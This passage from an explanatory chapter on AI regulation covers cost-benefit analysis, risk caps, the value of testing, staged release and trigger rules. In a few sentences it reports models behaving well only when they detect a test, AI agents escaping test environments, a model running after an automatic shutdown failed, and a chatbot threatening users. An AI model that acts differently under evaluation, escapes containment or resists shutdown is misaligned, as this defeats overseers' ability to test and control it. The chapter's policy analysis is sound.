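The entry is also incomplete on the side of benefits, since the figures for losses assume that defenders don't use the same models.

The model is more useful for deciding what to do. Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the loss. The regulator can't do much about the number of gangs if they live abroad, but it could require firms to keep backups that attackers can't reach. If that lowered the chance that a firm can't restore its files from 40% to 20%, it would save $162 million a year at the capabilities of late 2025 and $324 million a year at the higher capabilities.

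## Putting benefits and harms on one scale

Better backups that save $162 million a year are worth requiring only if they cost less than that. Cost-benefit analysis is the standard way to check. An analyst adds up the gains and losses of an action in one unit, usually money, and compares the totals.

### The procedure

1. **Choose the baseline.** This is the counterfactual without the rule, so precautions that companies would take anyway are neither a cost nor a benefit of it.
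2. **List who gains and who loses.** The list should include people who never bought the product, such as pedestrians, and people who would lose a useful service.
3. **Convert the effects into one unit.** Money is the usual choice.
4. **Discount the future.** At a discount rate of 2% a year, $100 million in ten years is worth $82 million today. At 7% it is worth $51 million.
5. **Test the sensitivity.** The analyst changes each uncertain assumption and sees whether the answer changes.

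The third step is the most contested because it puts a dollar value on lives. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death, so their value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure applies to small reductions in risk, and few people would accept $10 million in exchange for certain death.

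Quality-adjusted life years measure health by counting a year in full health as one and a year in poor health as a fraction, so four years at half of full health count as two. In breast screening, this unit can measure both the years gained from an early diagnosis and the months lost to treating a harmless tumour.

### An invented safeguard rule

Suppose the regulator is considering a rule that AI companies must verify the identity of anyone who wants to use a model's most advanced hacking abilities. Under the baseline, companies keep their current voluntary checks. These are the yearly effects, at $10 million per death and $150,000 per quality-adjusted life year:

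| Who | Effect of the rule | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | They pay for the checks | −$40 million |
| Security researchers and their clients | Some wait for access or never get it | −$30 million |
| Firms | Criminals hold fewer of them to ransom | +$24 million |
| Hospital patients | One fewer dies because an attack has shut down a hospital | +$10 million |
| Hospital patients | Others keep 40 quality-adjusted life years | +$6 million |
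| **Total** | | **−$30 million** |

On these figures, the rule does more harm than good. But it might also make a $10 billion attack on a payment system less likely, and nobody knows by how much. The regulator can still calculate how far the annual probability of an attack would have to fall to justify the cost. It is $30 million divided by $10 billion, or 0.3 percentage points.

If the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 without the rule, the checks would have to lower it by 30%. If it is 1 in 20, a cut of 6% is enough. If it is below about 1 in 333, even preventing every such attack would not justify the rule. The regulator still has to judge which of these chances is closest to the truth, but it no longer needs a precise estimate.

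The break-even point falls to 0.2 points if a death is valued at $20 million, and rises to 0.6 if the lost access costs twice as much as expected. The discount rate makes no difference because the costs and benefits occur together every year. It would matter if companies had to pay at the start for protection that came a decade later.

A break-even calculation can also start from the benefit and find the highest tolerable rate of harm. *CostNav* (2025), a test for delivery robots, puts revenue at $3.49 a trip and prices injuries to pedestrians by severity. Even with no other costs, the robots would lose money if their rate of minor injuries exceeded 3.7% or their rate of serious injuries exceeded 0.12%. These limits show when the operator would go out of business, but they are little help in judging whether pedestrians are better off.

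### Could US regulatory review block an AI rule?

US federal agencies must prepare a cost-benefit analysis for any large rule. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews both and can press for changes. A rule on AI may reduce AI's benefits, and the analysis counts that loss as a cost.

The review alone would probably not stop a rule on frontier models. Agencies often write the analysis after settling on the rule, and they withdraw only about 6% of rules at this stage. The office has the most influence over narrow technical rules, where the figures are good enough to choose between options. A president can usually get a rule through review if they want it, and can stop one without a cost-benefit analysis.

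Opponents take most major rules to court, where about 30% of challenged rules fail. Judges seldom check the arithmetic, and have mostly required agencies to give a reason for each choice. They may become stricter, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended a long-standing doctrine of deference to agencies.

The official figures can be incomplete. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report to it every quarter. The department estimated that reporting would take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. The department did not convert the hours into dollars, and industry groups called the number far too low.

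Even so, the highest estimate Rinehart quotes from a critic, $815,500 per company, would total only about $12 million a year for all 15. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that such rules, which only require developers to register or report, have little downside. It reserves careful cost-benefit analysis for rules that restrict what companies may deploy. That argument seems right when a rule covers a handful of developers, but paperwork for tens of thousands of businesses can cost billions.

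### Britain's analysis in 2023

The British government commissioned a study before deciding how to regulate AI. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023) compared a central AI regulator and changes to each sector's rules with a baseline of no new AI rules. The consultants modelled the effects on AI sales and investment, the cost of compliance and the cost to the government.

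Bans on particular systems reduced the value of the AI market far more than any other measure. Greater consumer trust could offset some of the cost of regulation, though the consultants at Frontier Economics had little evidence on this. They did not estimate the harm that regulation would prevent, because they thought this was not yet possible. The totals therefore include the cost of a ban but not the harm it would prevent, and the consultants warned against reading the numbers on their own.

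### California's estimate

California produced fuller figures for a package of privacy rules that includes some of the first American rules on automated decisions. Businesses must audit their cybersecurity, assess the privacy risks of how they use personal data, and let people opt out of some automated decisions on matters such as jobs and loans. The state's privacy regulator voted 5–0 for the package in July 2025, according to DWT's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). The package took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Bass Berry's *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*, and businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027.

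The first column of figures below comes from the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024). The others come from its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which reflects changes the agency made in 2025.

| Part of the package | First-year cost, 2024 draft | Ten-year cost, final version | Ten-year quantified benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0 billion | $3.44 billion | $282 billion, together with risk assessments |
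| Risk assessments | $207 million | $621 million | Included above |
| Automated decisions | $835 million | $448 million | None |
| Updates to existing rules | $369 million | $328 million | None |
| **Total** | **$3.5 billion** | **$4.8 billion** | **$282 billion** |

The draft would have cost $9.7 billion over ten years, so the changes halved the cost. Much of the saving is real. For instance, the final rules on automated decisions cover only about 10% of the 52,326 businesses in the original estimate. But some of it comes from a new baseline. Existing law already requires reasonable security, so the agency assumed that every business already follows a cybersecurity framework and would need 30% fewer hours for an audit.

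Critics think the cost estimates are too low. CMC (2024), in comments published by the California Chamber of Commerce, calculated that 30% higher pay rates would add over $1 billion to the first estimate. Rinehart points out that the agency priced risk assessments at $56.40 an hour, while outside consultants charge about $148.

Rinehart also uses the state's figures to estimate that the draft rules on automated decisions would cost $18–28 billion over ten years, which looks like a mistake. A first-year cost of $835 million plus $125–250 million in each of the next nine years adds up to $2.0–3.1 billion before discounting. Rinehart's totals match the result of treating that ten-year sum as a yearly cost.

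The benefits are a bigger problem. The only benefit in the total is the money businesses would save through less cybercrime, which grows from $1.0 billion in 2028 to $111 billion in 2037. In a preliminary estimate, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) assumed that the rules would prevent 10% of certain cybercrimes. If that is still the assumption, those crimes would cost California $1.1 trillion in 2037 without the rules. That is more than twice the current worldwide estimate for cybercrime of about $500 billion a year, cited in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

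The estimated benefit also rose from $186 billion to $282 billion after the agency narrowed the rules and delayed the audits. The package could still be worthwhile, since it would cover its costs even if the benefit estimate were 50 times too high. The disagreement over hourly pay matters little by comparison.

### Four objections

**Unquantified effects tend to count as zero.** The agency expects less discrimination and more control over personal information, but could not reliably quantify either. On the numbers alone, it should have dropped the rules on automated decisions, which cost $448 million and have no quantified benefit. The agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* has the same problem with a stricter alternative. It lists the cost as $19.6 billion and the benefit as $186 billion, the same as for the draft, because the agency could not estimate how much more the stricter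 version would achieve. When only its extra cost is counted, a stricter version will always look worse than the draft.

Break-even analysis helps here too. The rules on automated decisions cost about $45 million a year, or a little over a dollar for each of California's 39 million residents. They are worth having if residents would on average pay more than that for the protection, which seems likely.

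The omissions can also favour regulation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the largest cost of AI rules may be the products nobody develops because of them. Such losses are real but hard to estimate, and California's $4.8 billion figure leaves them out. An honest analysis would list the missing items on both sides and estimate how large each would have to be to reverse the result.

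**Benefits and harms fall on different people.** Suppose software for sorting job applications saves 10,000 employers $3,000 a year each, or $30 million in total. It also wrongly rejects 500 applicants, who lose $40,000 each, or $20 million. The net gain is $10 million, but the applicants receive none of it.

The traditional reply is that the employers could compensate the applicants and still gain overall. But the applicants are worse off if this doesn't happen, so a regulator could make compensation a condition of using the software. The regulator could also give extra weight to losses suffered by poorer people, though any choice of weight, including equal weight, is a moral judgement. If a dollar lost by an applicant counted as two, the software would do $10 million more harm than good.

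**Averages can hide harm to small groups.** Imagine that screening software finds one extra cancer per 1,000 patients among 95,000 people, but misses five more per 1,000 among 5,000 people who were rare in its training data. Overall, doctors find 70 more cancers (95 minus 25), but reporting only this total would hide the 25 additional missed cancers in the smaller group. With separate results for each group, hospitals could use the software only for the first group and find 95 more cancers. This objection therefore supports more detailed cost-benefit analysis, provided that the groups are large enough to measure.

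**Some harms violate rights, and nobody should trade them for money.** If the hiring software rejected the 500 applicants because of their race, most people would say that $30 million in savings did not justify it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that researchers still struggle to express harms to fundamental rights in risk-management terms.

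No system can reduce the chance of a rights violation to zero, and human recruiters discriminate too. A regulator with few inspectors has to choose which violations to pursue. It can count cases to decide where its inspectors would prevent the most violations, and still refuse to accept profit as a justification for discrimination.

### A limit that no benefit can buy off

Cost-benefit analysis is least convincing for disasters. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks now, because regulation would delay extraordinary benefits. The paper replies that even Cass Sunstein, a prominent advocate of cost-benefit analysis, does not recommend it where there is a risk of catastrophe. He instead recommends finding the cheapest way to reach a goal, which still requires someone to set the goal.

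A risk threshold fixes a level of risk above which an activity must stop or become safer, whatever its benefits. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. At that rate, a fleet that flew 100 million hours a year would have one such failure every ten years. An airline can't justify exceeding the limit by showing that its passengers would gain a lot from cheaper tickets.

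Engineers could not verify this limit by counting failures in flight, because even with no failures it would take about 3.7 billion flight hours to bring the top of the 95% interval down to one in a billion. They instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts and the number of backups. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for the parts of a model.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI. It argues that the public should help set them, because engineers have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear.

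AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability is only a proxy for risk. The same model is more dangerous if anyone can download it than if only a few vetted hospitals can use it.

### The proposal for common thresholds

The companies' thresholds are also hard to compare. Anterola and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to expected harm and OpenAI's to what a model can do, while Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. The researchers propose common minimum standards, which any company could exceed.

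They measure misuse by expected harm, which they estimate with Murray and colleagues' risk-modelling method and then adjust for how widely the company releases the model. They estimate that misuse of a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year if any paying customer could use it. To get below $1 billion, the company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have under that release.

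These figures are illustrations based on the researchers' own assumptions. The $1 billion comes from a legal definition of a single catastrophe, but the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up largely of ordinary crimes such as phishing. The yearly total also leaves out the benefit to defenders. If defenders' use of AI prevented three-quarters of the harm from ordinary crimes, it would fall to $30.7 billion.

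The proposed trigger for extra safeguards doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A model reaches the lowest level of the scale when it completes AISI's 32-step network attack within a fixed computing budget. To guard against a lucky run, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of the confidence interval for the model's success rate to be above zero, but under their method a single success is enough to meet that requirement. Leading models have since beaten a much harder network, which makes the higher levels more relevant.

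For biological weapons, they could not set a usable threshold because there are too few past attacks to provide a baseline, and no test is both widely validated and broad enough to cover every step of an attack. For AI that automates AI research, they propose a trigger when a model speeds up progress to at least five times the trend for at least three months. This trigger is a warning sign rather than a measure of harm, since faster progress also brings benefits.

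### Limits that leak

A risk limit set per month or per product can still allow a large total risk. A 1% chance of catastrophe each month adds up to 70% over ten years. In a scenario modelled in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a monthly ceiling guarantees only that the total probability of catastrophe stays below 77.2%. According to the paper, a risk budget for the whole period would limit the total directly.

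Comparisons with existing models can miss risk in a similar way. Many developers ask only how much risk a new model adds to a baseline, such as their last model or a competitor's. If each model were 5% riskier than the one before, every release would look acceptable, yet the risk would double after 15 releases. Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines could hide such a rise across the industry.

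### Netting ordinary harms and capping severe ones

Many regulators and companies combine the two approaches by weighing ordinary harms against benefits but capping the probability of severe harm. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so costs matter. Under a similar policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one AI developer will stop development if a model reaches a critical risk threshold and the company can't reduce the risk. Below the threshold, the company considers both risks and benefits.

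Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, state the mixed rule formally for systems built on language models. They choose the eligible system with the highest net value, meaning its benefits minus its running costs and the expected cost of failures that can sensibly be priced. A system is eligible only if the probability of each severe failure is below its cap. Severe failures have no price in the formula, so no amount of benefit can make up for exceeding a cap.

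The rules give different results in this invented example. A company can release a model in three ways, and the possible catastrophe is an attack that kills 100,000 people. At $10 million per death, the attack would cost $1 trillion.

| Who can use the model | Benefit minus ordinary harm, per year | Chance of catastrophe, per year | Expected cost of catastrophe | Net value with everything priced |
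|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $700 million | 1 in 2,000 | $500 million | $200 million |
| Any subscriber | $550 million | 1 in 20,000 | $50 million | $500 million |
| Vetted customers | $260 million | 1 in 500,000 | $2 million | $258 million |

The company should let anyone download the model if only ordinary harms count, but sell subscriptions instead if the possible catastrophe is also counted. If the risk of catastrophe is capped at 1 in 100,000, the company may serve only vetted customers.

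The cap is expensive. Moving from subscribers to vetted customers gives up $290 million a year to prevent an average of 4.8 deaths, or about $60 million per death. That is six times the value of a statistical life used in the table. If the probabilities were reliable, a defender of cost-benefit analysis would have a strong argument that the money could save more lives elsewhere.

Estimates of the chance of catastrophe usually aren't reliable. If the true chances were more than about six times the estimates, vetted access would be the better choice even with everything priced. Published estimates for AI catastrophes differ by much more than a factor of six. The cap therefore partly protects against an estimate that is too low, but the regulator also needs an estimate to enforce the cap. If the chance of catastrophe from a release to vetted customers were ten times higher than the company thought,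 that release would also exceed the cap.

The mixed rule works only if few harms are on the capped list. If the regulator capped deaths from driverless cars close to zero, it would ban cars that seem to prevent many more serious injuries than they cause. Caps make more sense for harms that are enormous, irreversible and hard to estimate. The regulator could therefore weigh benefits against harms for driverless cars and cancer screening, while checking the results for small groups. It could do the same for chatbots, with separate figures for teenagers. Cyberattacks need both parts of the rule. The regulator would weigh the harm from ordinary ransomware against the benefits to defenders, and cap the probability of an attack that disables a payment system.

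## Acting now or waiting for more evidence

To cap the chance of an attack on a payment system, a regulator has to estimate that chance, and its current estimates are poor. It could wait for better ones, but an attack might come first. If it acts now, it may impose a costly rule that turns out to be useless.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice between acting now and waiting for more evidence the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about the systems' effects. Acting too early risks "entrenching ineffective interventions", but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. The report, which drew on more than 100 experts, makes no policy recommendations and does not say which mistake is worse.

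Later statements have put more weight on the danger of waiting. In July 2026, the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of scientists that the UN General Assembly set up, described the problem as evidence that may become clear only when it is too late to act on, without mentioning the danger of acting too early. At the report's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026).

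Yoshua Bengio chairs the first report and co-chairs the UN panel. In February he said some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). By September, AI agents had broken out of several companies' test environments, and Bengio called for immediate action in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. These events are a good reason to act soon, but they don't show which rules would work.

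### What a test is worth

Suppose the regulator must decide whether to approve software that reads mammograms without a radiologist. The software has an 80% chance of working well and doing $100 million of good over five years, and a 20% chance of missing so many tumours that it does $300 million more harm than good. The expected value of approval, in millions of dollars, is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. Rejection has an expected value of zero, so approval is the better choice.

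Now suppose a perfect test could show in advance whether the software is good or bad. The regulator would approve good software and reject bad software, for an expected value of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, or $80 million. Without the test, the expected value is $20 million, so the test is worth up to $60 million. Economists call this difference the value of information.

A test is useful only if one of its possible results would change the decision. OpenAI, for example, cancelled the release of a model over safety concerns at the end of September 2026, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

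Information is worth most when the options look about equally good, so the most alarming risk is not always the most useful one to study. A perfect test of the mammography software would be worth the most, $75 million, if the software had a 25% chance of being harmful, because approval and rejection would then be equally good. At a 1% chance, the test would be worth only $3 million, because the regulator would almost always approve the software anyway. At 90%, it would be worth $10 million.

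Real tests make mistakes. The table shows how the value falls if the test is equally accurate for good and bad software.

| Accuracy of the test | Expected value with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 million | $60 million |
| 90% | $66 million | $46 million |
| 70% | $38 million | $18 million |
| 60% | $24 million | $4 million |
| 50% | $20 million | Nothing |

If the test is less than about 57% accurate, it is worthless because the regulator should approve software even when it fails the test. In this example, each percentage point of good software that the test wrongly rejects costs $0.8 million, while each percentage point of bad software that it wrongly clears costs $0.6 million. The first figure is higher because good software is four times as common, even though a single wrong approval does more damage than a single wrong rejection.

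Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose AI models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a model might behave well only during tests. If half of all harmful systems passed an otherwise perfect test this way, the test would be worth $30 million instead of $60 million. One in nine approved systems would be harmful, and a regulator that trusted the test would think none were.

### Slow tests and irreversible harm

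Patients go without good software during testing. If the software's benefits and harms are spread evenly over the five years, waiting one year for a perfect test reduces the expected value from $80 million to $64 million. The test is still worth $44 million. It would stop being worthwhile if it took more than three years and nine months.

The limit is nine months for a product that a newer version will replace after a year. The Swedish trial of AI in breast screening took more than four years from its first enrolments to its main result. That may be acceptable for a screening programme that runs for decades, but most chatbots would be obsolete long before such a trial ended.

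The regulator could also approve the software at once and learn from its use. Suppose a year of use would show whether the software is good or bad as reliably as a year of testing. The software's expected value during that year is $4 million, a fifth of $20 million. The regulator then keeps the software if it is good and withdraws it if it is bad, which is worth $64 million over the other four years.

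| | Approve at once | Test for a year first |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can withdraw the software after a year | $68 million | $64 million |
| Nobody can withdraw it | $20 million | $64 million |

If withdrawal is possible, approving at once is slightly better than testing first. If it isn't, testing first is worth more than three times as much as approving at once. Models that anyone can download fall under the second case, since their developers can't recall the copies.

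Being able to withdraw a product doesn't help if the damage happens too quickly, and an attack on a payment system could be over in hours. If bad software did all $300 million of its harm in the first year, immediate approval would again be worth only $20 million, even with the power to withdraw it.

For a product already in use, waiting for evidence means leaving it on the market. If a regulator studies chatbots for another year before acting, suicidal users will keep talking to them in the meantime. Users lose none of the benefits during the study, but any harm continues.

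### How much proof to require

The mammography example also implies a standard of proof. Without a test, the regulator should approve the software as long as the chance of harm is below 25%. If bad software would do $10 billion of net damage instead of $300 million, the limit falls to about 1%.

Inexpensive rules need less evidence to justify them than costly ones. Even if the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule cost about $12 million a year, the critics' figure, it would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack by 0.12 percentage points.

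In public debate, people often assume that every rule needs the same standard of proof. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments make major policy commitments. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument when he vetoed an AI safety bill that year. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, is partly a reply to both arguments.

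A high standard of evidence is reasonable because nobody can check estimates of unprecedented disasters against past data, and rules can outlast the fears that led to them. Advocates of evidence-based policy also want to know AI's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. A rule aimed at something criminals could already do without AI may prevent little harm.

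Casper and his co-authors respond that the available evidence is a biased sample, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. A developer can easily train a model not to insult a demographic group, but subtler bias in how the model describes people may remain.

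A high standard of evidence is least suitable for harms without precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth, and those successes had made it easier to dismiss safety warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in three.

Industries have also used demands for proof to delay regulation. Casper et al. quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and his co-authors see a similar conflict of interest in the 2024 article, because five of its 17 authors had ties to AI companies that it did not disclose. The article was later updated with a general note that several authors had unlisted affiliations.

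This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but we can learn little from it about how dangerous AI is. By 1965, large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco industry was disputing them. There is no comparable body of evidence on an AI disaster, and someone with no financial interest could reasonably doubt that such a disaster is likely.

### Where the two sides agree

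The disagreement shrinks when the debate turns to particular rules. Casper and his co-authors distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence.

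Advocates of evidence-based policy want many of the same measures. By 2025 they were asking governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about safety, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They too cite tobacco and fossil fuels as cases where companies exploited uncertainty.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* lists 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. As of February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of them, while the UK and the US had each adopted one, a government institute that studies AI risks. California has since required developers to report certain incidents.

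Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for a duty to record risks because companies have a reason not to write dangers down. One legal advice site warns them that an engineer's email about a design fault could help the other side win a lawsuit. A duty to record risks removes the advantage of staying silent.

The remaining disagreement is about substantive rules for harms that have not occurred, such as a ban on releasing models that could help someone build a biological weapon. Process rules can't settle this if the evidence they produce remains ambiguous. A regulator would then have to weigh the harm of a needless ban against the harm of a disaster that a ban would have prevented, as in the mammography example, and accept that it may be wrong.

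### Deciding twice

A regulator can sometimes decide in stages. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a policy with two. The regulator first chooses between full release and a trial with a limited number of users. It then uses what it has learned to decide whether to allow the system for everyone or remove it from the market. The regulator skips the trial if the expected benefits already exceed the expected harm.

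The economic model has one developer, who bears little of the harm that the system does to other people. The developer is at least as optimistic about the risks as the regulator, which can't observe what the developer believes.

A larger trial is more likely to reveal a problem, but it also exposes more people to that problem. The best trial size depends on what Guerreiro and colleagues call the information benefit-cost ratio, which is the expected future gain from learning the truth divided by the expected net harm of using the system now.

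This invented example has two periods of equal length. If everyone uses a system, its users gain $100 million per period. The regulator thinks there is an even chance that the system also does $400 million of harm per period to other people. Full release would therefore lose $100 million on average in the first period. If the regulator knew the truth by the second period, it would release the system only if it was harmless, for an average gain of $50 million. The ratio of the second-period gain to the first-period loss is 50 ÷ 100, or 0.5.

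Suppose also that the chance of learning the truth is the square root of the share of people in the trial. A trial of 1% of the population then has a 10% chance of success, and a trial of 25% has a 50% chance. The model's best share is then (ratio ÷ 2)², or 6.25%. That trial does $6.25 million of expected net harm and has a 25% chance of revealing the truth, which is worth $12.5 million. A trial of 25% would do $25 million of expected net harm and gain $25 million, so the two would cancel out.

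### Why taxes fail in the model

Economists usually recommend a tax equal to the harm a product does to others. The developer then has the same reason to avoid the harm as society does. In the model, the tax works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk.

Suppose instead that the developer thinks the chance of harm is only 10%. If the regulator charges for actual damage afterwards, the developer expects to pay 10% of $400 million, or $40 million per period. It can earn up to $100 million from users, so it releases the system to everyone. The tax is the right size, but the developer thinks it probably won't have to pay it. In practice, a company that causes a large enough disaster would also go bankrupt before it paid the full amount.

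The regulator could charge the developer in advance for expected harm, using the regulator's own estimate. The charge would be $200 million for full release and proportionally less for a trial. Full release would then lose money, so the developer would run a trial, but the trial would be too large. The developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the system is harmless and will go on to earn $100 million. Its own ratio is 0.9, so it would enrol about 20% of the population, more than three times the best share.

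A charge of $280 million would reduce this developer's trial to the right size, but a developer who shared the regulator's estimate would need a charge of only $200 million. If the regulator set the charge by asking developers what they believed, optimistic developers would claim to be pessimistic to lower their charge. If it set the same charge for everyone, some trials would be too large and others too small.

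A limit on users avoids this problem because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so each would use the full allowance of 6.25%. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax that confiscated the revenue of any developer who departed from the best choice would have the same effect, but such a tax is really a limit.

The policy is optimal only under the regulator's beliefs. One alternative is to release the system to everyone in the first period and withdraw it if it proves harmful. Compared with that, the limited trial is better by about $56 million if the true chance of harm is 50%, but worse by about $124 million if the developer's estimate of 10% is correct, partly because the trial will then probably reveal nothing and leave a good system off the market. A regulator that is much too pessimistic can therefore do more damage with this policy than an optimistic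 developer would do without it.

The model also leaves out competition between developers. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that powerful firms may influence the regulator, that harms are hard to measure, and that high compliance costs could hold back innovation. In an extension of the model, users underestimate how much a product harms them and are willing to pay too much for it, so the developer has even less reason to be careful. This extension might apply to chatbots that encourage unhealthy dependence.

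If nobody can reverse a release, the policy becomes a single decision to allow systems with a positive expected value and forbid the rest. This rule would approve the mammography software, which is worth $20 million on average, even though testing it first would be worth $64 million. The rule leaves out the value of testing because people in the model learn about a system only by releasing it to users. Laboratory tests therefore matter more for irreversible releases than the model implies.

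### When faster release teaches more

Guerreiro and colleagues summarise two economic models from 2024 that support opposite conclusions about how quickly to adopt AI. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the risk of disaster simply as time passes, which is a reason to delay. In Joshua Gans's model, people learn about AI's harms by adopting it, so delay also postpones the evidence, and faster adoption can be better if it is reversible. The mammography example shows the same effect, where immediate approval is valued at $68 million and testing first at $64 million.

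Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects serious risks from AI but thinks the only way to address them is to "ship product and learn". This argument fits driverless cars fairly well, because Waymo needed millions of miles on public roads to measure its crash rate, and a regulator can suspend the cars if the rate rises.

The argument is much weaker for AI-assisted cyberattacks. The evidence from use would be the attacks themselves, and criminals would keep any model they had already downloaded. Cancer screening is in between. A hospital can switch off its screening software, but if its radiologists have lost skills or found other jobs, it can't quickly go back to screening without it.

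Gans's model therefore applies only where use produces evidence quickly and people can still reverse adoption. Developers benefit from believing that both conditions hold, so a regulator should check each condition before accepting the argument.

### Staged release

Staged release applies the two-stage policy in more than two steps. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 1,000. If the company releases it to a million people at once, it will harm about 1,000 of them. If the company starts with 1,000 users, adds 10,000 more and then checks for problems, the chatbot will have harmed about 11 people by the time the company stops the release.

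This works less well for rare harms. If a harm affected one user in a million, the chance of seeing even one case among those 11,000 users would be only about 1%. Even finding no cases among 100,000 users would rule out only rates above about one in 27,000. Small trials can also miss harms that take years to appear, or that arise only when almost everyone uses a product.

Choosing who gets access is another problem. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. Guerreiro and colleagues present it as a real case of a company limiting deployment to learn about risks. A trial with trusted users can show whether a model makes dangerous mistakes and how much it helps defenders, but not what criminals would do with it, because the company has kept them out. Tests by professional hackers can provide some of that missing evidence.

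Each stage also needs a reliable way to stop. According to Fladgate, an automatic shutdown failed on 20 September 2026, and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. A regulator that relies on withdrawal should make the company demonstrate that withdrawal works before the first stage begins.

### Rules that start on a trigger

A government can also adopt a rule now that takes effect only after a measurable event. People who disagree about whether AI will soon be able to hack banks may still agree on what to do if it can. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that leading developers have similarly begun to restrict models that exceed the companies' internal risk thresholds.

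A trigger must leave enough time to act. Suppose a regulator considers a model dangerous once it can complete hacking tasks that take a human expert 60 hours, and companies need a year to put the required safeguards in place. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every eight months, as the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in late 2025, it grows almost threefold in a year, so the trigger should be set at about 21 hours.

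If the doubling time is 4.7 months, as the institute later estimated, a model would go from 21 hours to 60 in about seven months, and the safeguards would arrive five months late. For them to be ready in time, the trigger would have to be at about 10 hours. A regulator could write the required lead time into the rule and recalculate the trigger whenever the estimate changes.

A trigger for safeguards should not depend on one test, because models can behave differently when they are being tested. A serious incident or a sudden rise in misuse could also activate it. The safeguards should then take effect automatically, since a trigger that only starts a review postpones the difficult decision.

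The main danger of acting early is entrenching a mistake. A rule that expires after three years unless legislators renew it reduces that risk, but companies may put off expensive safety work in the hope that the rule will lapse.

### Building government capacity first

Neither staged release nor a trigger will work if the government can't interpret the results. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should prepare to regulate before they decide whether to. They recommend collecting information from developers, protecting whistleblowers, testing models before release and writing legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Institutions take years to build, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious may finish too late.

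Winter and Bullock's approach should appeal to people who disagree about AI's risks. If the risks turn out to be small, the government has spent some public money but has not kept useful products off the market. The main weakness is that preparation prevents no harm by itself, and a government could use it as an excuse to put off rules that it already has enough evidence to adopt. Some of the measures may also burden companies more than the "negligible" amount they expect. Compulsory testing before release, for instance, can delay a product.

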